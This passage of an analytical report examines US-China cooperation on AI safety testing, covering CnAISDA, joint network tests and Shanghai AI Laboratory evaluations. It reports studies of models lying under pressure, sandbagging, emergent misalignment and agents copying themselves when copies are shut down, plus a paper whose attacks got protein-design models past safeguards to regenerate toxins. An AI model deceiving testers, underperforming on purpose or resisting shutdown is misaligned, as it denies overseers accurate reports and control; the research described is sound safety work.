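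The choice of words would also matter most between the United States and China. If Bessent's "best practices" for testing became an exchange of *anquan* tests, the Chinese side could reasonably bring its list of 31 risks, which includes harming the national image, and CAISI could bring its count of how often Chinese models repeat Party narratives. Each side would then be testing for faults that the other might regard as correct answers. Experts could avoid this by leaving out the general term and naming the behaviour they want to test, such as a model underperforming on purpose when it recognises a test.

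Even then, access to models would be a problem. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model properly without being able to examine it, and Asia Society's analysts expect Washington to interpret this as a request for American technology. The analysts warn that the two sides could talk past each other if one uses "AI safety" to mean cyber defence and the other uses it to mean access to models.

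Xiao suggests starting with something simpler, a designated contact for AI emergencies in each relevant agency. Guo said in September that China was ready to continue exchanges through the "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same report, Bessent names uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible subjects. The emergency contacts could work without an agreed translation of anquan, but they would need a list of events that each side must report. The list should include the escape of an AI agent, whether officials consider it a safety failure or a security breach.

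## Joint technical work with Chinese institutions since 2025

Researchers have cooperated more than the two governments have, but less than the many calls for cooperation might suggest. Chinese laboratories run British and American test software on models from both countries, leading scientists from China and the West sign the same statements, and a few universities publish papers together. But much of the Chinese research on these dangers addresses similar problems to Western work, often with the same tools, without Western participants.

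### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, three days before Kyle renamed the British institute. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch. The association has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
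- Peking University
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

In June 2025 the association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

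Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main job is to represent China in conversations with other countries' institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has publicly championed the association, wrote that it was "established with government support", but it is unclear which ministry gave that support. Its creation placed no new requirements on Chinese developers.

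The association is therefore not a government testing body, but some of its members test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Their tests range from content that harms the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests sometimes hard to judge. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test would have to approach one of these members, and its choice would largely determine which kind of anquan was tested. It might also want to know more about the China Center for Information Industry Development, which offers testing services to the military industry and has little obvious connection with AI safety.

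The Chinese name ends in 研究网络, "research network", and Fu's English-language article also used "Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the organisers may have preferred "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. The English texts also use both "safety" and "security". DigiChina reported on 6 February that the association's website offered dialogue with "AI security research institutions around the world", although the Paris programme called the association the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute eight days later, but the website's wording was probably just a translation of anquan.

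The same thing happened in the document the association presented at its launch. The English version uses "safety" almost throughout, but a proposal on technical safeguards calls for "international AI security research networks" and for the exchange of "security research and technical tools". The Chinese version uses anquan in both places. Another proposal is for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and give early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is much closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Chinese standard for chatbots.

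### The international network and its tests

China was still not a member of the international network in December 2025, when the members dropped "safety" from its name. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members that had met in San Francisco a year earlier. The participant lists for the network's first three joint tests do not include a Chinese body either.

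The network ran its first test shortly before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on one model to learn how institutes in different countries could test together. In February 2025 members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led that test, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

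The third test, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to Singapore AISI in *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report*. The AI Security Institute lists the same nine participants as for the second test.

The United States is missing from the second and third lists, although its institute helped lead the first test. The change of administration is a likelier cause than the institute's new name, since the institute's founding director resigned shortly after Trump took office. The new name cannot explain the absence because Lutnick announced it four months after the second test.

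One member of the network, Singapore, has separately collaborated with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. Singer and colleagues also report that the British institute had approached Chinese organisations, but do not say what came of it.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first evaluation

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the fullest Chinese counterpart to the British and American tests. The researchers tested eight Chinese and ten Western models, following a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. For each danger, they considered where people would use a model, the source of the threat, and the abilities needed to cause the harm. They set a yellow line for early warnings, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line for intolerable outcomes, beyond which developers should suspend work on the model.

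| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models beyond it |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models beyond it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models beyond the yellow line |
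| Biological and chemical risks | The researchers could not rule out that most models were beyond the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not rated |

No model crossed a red line. The seven dangers do not include political speech, and most of them also appear on UK AISI's research agenda. To test whether models could change someone's vote, the researchers used American ballot measures from a collection that OpenAI had published, including one on benefits for app-based drivers. The word anquan covers both this work and the chatbot standard, but their test lists have little in common.

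The researchers used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, only to measure how capable the models were, and used other tools for the tests most relevant to misalignment. They ran two sets of agent tasks in Inspect. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that may require browsing the web and handling files, and the other was a set of problems from a programming competition. Each task ran in its own isolated environment, and an agent was allowed 75 messages per task. On GAIA, DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 50 per cent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 per cent and OpenAI's o4-mini 61 per cent. The researchers included these scores in a general measure of ability, which they plotted against each model's safety scores.

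One of those tests, of honesty, came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco that publishes the code for its MASK benchmark. The testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure to say something else, and finally ask whether it lied. For example, a model might correctly state that a drug failed its trial, but deny it when told to write as the manufacturer's press officer. The honesty score is

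H = (1 ÷ n) × Σ 1[sᵢ = bᵢ]

where bᵢ is the model's belief on question i, sᵢ is its statement under pressure, and n is the number of questions on which it took a clear position both times. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. A separate accuracy score measures how often the belief is true, so a model can be honest and wrong.

| Model | Developer | Honesty | Accuracy |
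|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 64.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 50.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 48.7% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 48.0% | 69.1% |

The ranking does not divide neatly by country, since two well-known American models did little better than DeepSeek's. But the highest scores were American, and the lowest, 45.2 per cent, belonged to another DeepSeek model. A state-backed Chinese laboratory published these results two months before CAISI's unflattering report on DeepSeek. Testers in both countries can evidently publish unfavourable results about the company, though they measured different faults.

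The laboratory's test for sandbagging is less convincing. The researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions to find its normal score. They then told it to aim for eight different target scores between 0 and 100 per cent and measured how far it missed. For targets below its normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed by 11 percentage points on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13, and QwQ-32B by 56. The researchers treated a large miss as safer because a model that cannot control its score is less able to hide its abilities.

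This test shows whether a model can underperform when told to, but not whether it would do so unasked because it recognised that it was being tested, which is what worried UK AISI's researchers. The laboratory found that models that follow instructions well are easier to make underperform, as one would expect if the test partly measures obedience.

### Misalignment in the 2026 edition

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas and tested 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on faulty answers in one narrow subject can become dishonest in others without anyone intending it. Researchers outside China had described the effect the year before.

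The researchers took four models whose weights anyone can download, three Chinese and one from Google, and trained them further on ordinary instructions mixed with wrong medical answers. They then repeated part of the honesty test. Reducing the share of wrong answers from 50 per cent to 1 per cent helped but did not solve the problem. At 1 per cent, the dishonesty rate was still about 30 percentage points higher than before the training for Alibaba's model and about 24 points higher for ByteDance's. Subtle errors often increased dishonesty as much as obvious ones.

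In another experiment, simulated users rewarded a model for agreeing with their biases, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations those users liked best. The model became more dishonest under pressure than models trained on the preferences of ordinary users. Neither experiment involved an attacker, so both concern safety in the engineers' sense.

The result for 1 per cent of wrong answers fits awkwardly with the 5 per cent limit on bad content in China's chatbot standard. The figures are not directly comparable, because the standard covers forbidden content and the experiment tested the effect of false medical answers added late in training. Even so, the comparison suggests that a rule written mainly to control what a model says might have little effect on whether it is honest.

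Liu and colleagues also designed a harder test of self-replication. An AI agent runs a service while an automatic process keeps shutting down copies of it to save computing resources. To keep the service running, the agent would have to set up a new deployment elsewhere. The agent is told that it "must take appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability", so one that copies itself may only be following instructions. Like the laboratory's earlier experiment with 21 models, the test is better evidence of what agents will do to finish a task than of any wish to survive.

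The researchers also tried simple remedies. When agents learned bad habits from their own records of past work, or reused unsafe tools they had made, a written reminder about safety reduced the problem in some cases but did not remove it. A Western developer could use that finding without knowing which sense of anquan the laboratory meant.

### Statements that both sides signed

In April 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore for a scientific exchange on AI safety and produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Leading contributors included Bengio, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The document divides the subject into three areas that all include misalignment: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

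The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, when Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action on research and governance. Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners. By June 2025 the group had issued three statements, warning that AI systems could threaten humanity's existence if they escape control or people use them maliciously. The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and issued a statement on keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control.

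Chinese experts also helped with the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle had cited in Munich. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel, Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. This is closer to joint work than a signature, because the writers had to agree on what the evidence showed.

The same few people appear repeatedly, including Yao, Xue and Zeng, who are also prominent in CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues call this group a minority within Chinese AI policy, which is mostly concerned with growth. The group's signatures show that some influential Chinese scientists mean roughly what Bengio means by AI safety, but they don't show that Chinese ministries do.

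These agendas do not provide funding or assign experiments, so it is hard to tell what research they led to. The best evidence that a shared text can influence later work comes from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same pledge as Western companies to publish a safety framework with thresholds for action. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presented a framework for models with downloadable weights. Its contributors came from Z.AI, as Zhipu now calls itself, and Concordia AI, both based in China. Zhipu may well have done this without Seoul, but the framework is the kind of document it had promised.

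### Papers with authors on both sides

Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China listed 13 technical papers that Chinese researchers published between June and September 2025. Two had at least one author affiliated with an American university, and a third had at least one affiliated with a university in Singapore. The editors described the list as a small selection, so it is weak evidence of how common such collaboration is, but the two American cases show that it is possible.

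In one paper, researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio studied what happens inside a model when a user instructs it to deceive. They asked whether the model's internal representation of a truth "flips", which is also the question in the paper's title. If it does, someone who can see inside a model might be able to detect a lie that its answers would not reveal.

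The other paper covers a more sensitive subject, the safeguards on AI models that design proteins. Researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton tested these safeguards by trying to get the models to regenerate 429 toxins and viral proteins that laboratory work had confirmed. The attacks succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time. Government researchers would probably need clearance to work on toxins, but the university researchers published their method and its success rate.

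It is unclear how many such papers appeared in 2026. Much of the visible Chinese work has only Chinese authors. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a new set of tests for advanced risks and was written entirely by researchers at Chinese institutions, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer and colleagues see an advantage in this, arguing that ideas about safety may last longer if each country adopts them for its own reasons than if governments try to build formal structures around them. That may be true, but parallel work gives neither side a way to check the other's results, and governments would need to check those results if they came to rely on them.

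### What each kind of work reveals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers four areas of research and the risks to a country of working on each with a rival. Joint tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities are risky because a partner could learn sensitive national security information from them. The existing work can be ordered similarly, from least to most revealing.

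| Kind of work | What a partner could learn | Example since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and priorities | Little that is not already public | The Singapore Consensus |
| Open test software | How testers run and score tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of Inspect and MASK |
| Methods for detecting deception | How to catch a lying model, and perhaps how to train one that escapes notice | The paper by Hangzhou Dianzi and Case Western Reserve |
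| Results on named models | Weaknesses that an attacker could use | Each side publishes results on the other's models, with no known exchange of unpublished ones |
| Model access | Abilities, safeguards and possibly weights | Public access only, with no known case of access to an unreleased model |

Definitions have spread mostly through evaluation software. A laboratory that runs the MASK benchmark also adopts its definition of honesty, and the Shanghai researchers mean the same thing by "sandbagging" as UK AISI does. Researchers could share these definitions without having to decide whether the work was safety or security.

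The paper on proteins complicates the order of the table, because the subject can matter more than the kind of work. A method for getting toxins out of a protein model could be dangerous even if the paper names no commercial product, while a method for testing honesty reveals little an enemy could use. Officials who wanted to start with something safe would probably do better with deception than with biology, although both governments find biological weapons easier to talk about.

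Limited access to models restricts what researchers can learn even when they need no partner. The Shanghai researchers used closed Western models through companies' paid online services, and warned that hidden safeguards in those services might distort the results. Such safeguards may also have distorted CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek.

The experiments on emergent misalignment needed models that the researchers could retrain, so only one of the four, Google's Gemma 3, was Western. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which makes retraining easier for American testers. If a joint project on misalignment required both sides to retrain each other's best models, American companies would have to share far more than Chinese ones.

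### Did the new names matter?

None of these projects seems to have begun, stopped or changed because an institute was renamed. CnAISDA was already public when Kyle spoke, and China had been outside the international network from the start. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first evaluation five months after the British renaming. Its researchers cited Inspect under the name AI Security Institute but described it in the same paragraph as the work of the UK AI Safety Institute, so the name apparently made no difference to them.

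*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* offers a reason, which is that public testing software survives changes in the institution that wrote it. It also warns that tools give only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results. The Shanghai laboratory and UK AISI both lack that authority.

The strongest case that the renaming affected joint work concerns the Americans. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues gave three reasons why CnAISDA might struggle to work with Washington: uncertainty about the renamed institute's future, the administration's preference for talking about opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. But they saw the renaming itself as grounds for cautious optimism, because CAISI kept many of its predecessor's functions.

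Other obstacles are easier to document. The Beijing Academy is on the American trade blacklist. American policymakers also worry that technical cooperation might improve Chinese capabilities that have military uses, and members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China.

Export controls may also affect the research. The Shanghai laboratory ran most of the downloadable models in its 2025 evaluation on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States has restricted for sale to China since 2022, and used online services for the largest ones. Eight chips is few for this kind of work, though the researchers did not blame export controls.

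The network also has a funding problem. The United States had committed $11 million to it, including $3.8 million through the Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. China was not going to receive this money, but a network short of funds has less reason to take on a difficult new member.

The effect of visa rules is harder to assess because researchers who expect trouble at a border may never propose a joint project, leaving no cancelled project to count. Xiao asked both governments to protect scientists from later travel difficulties, which suggests that the Chinese side, at least, takes this seriously.
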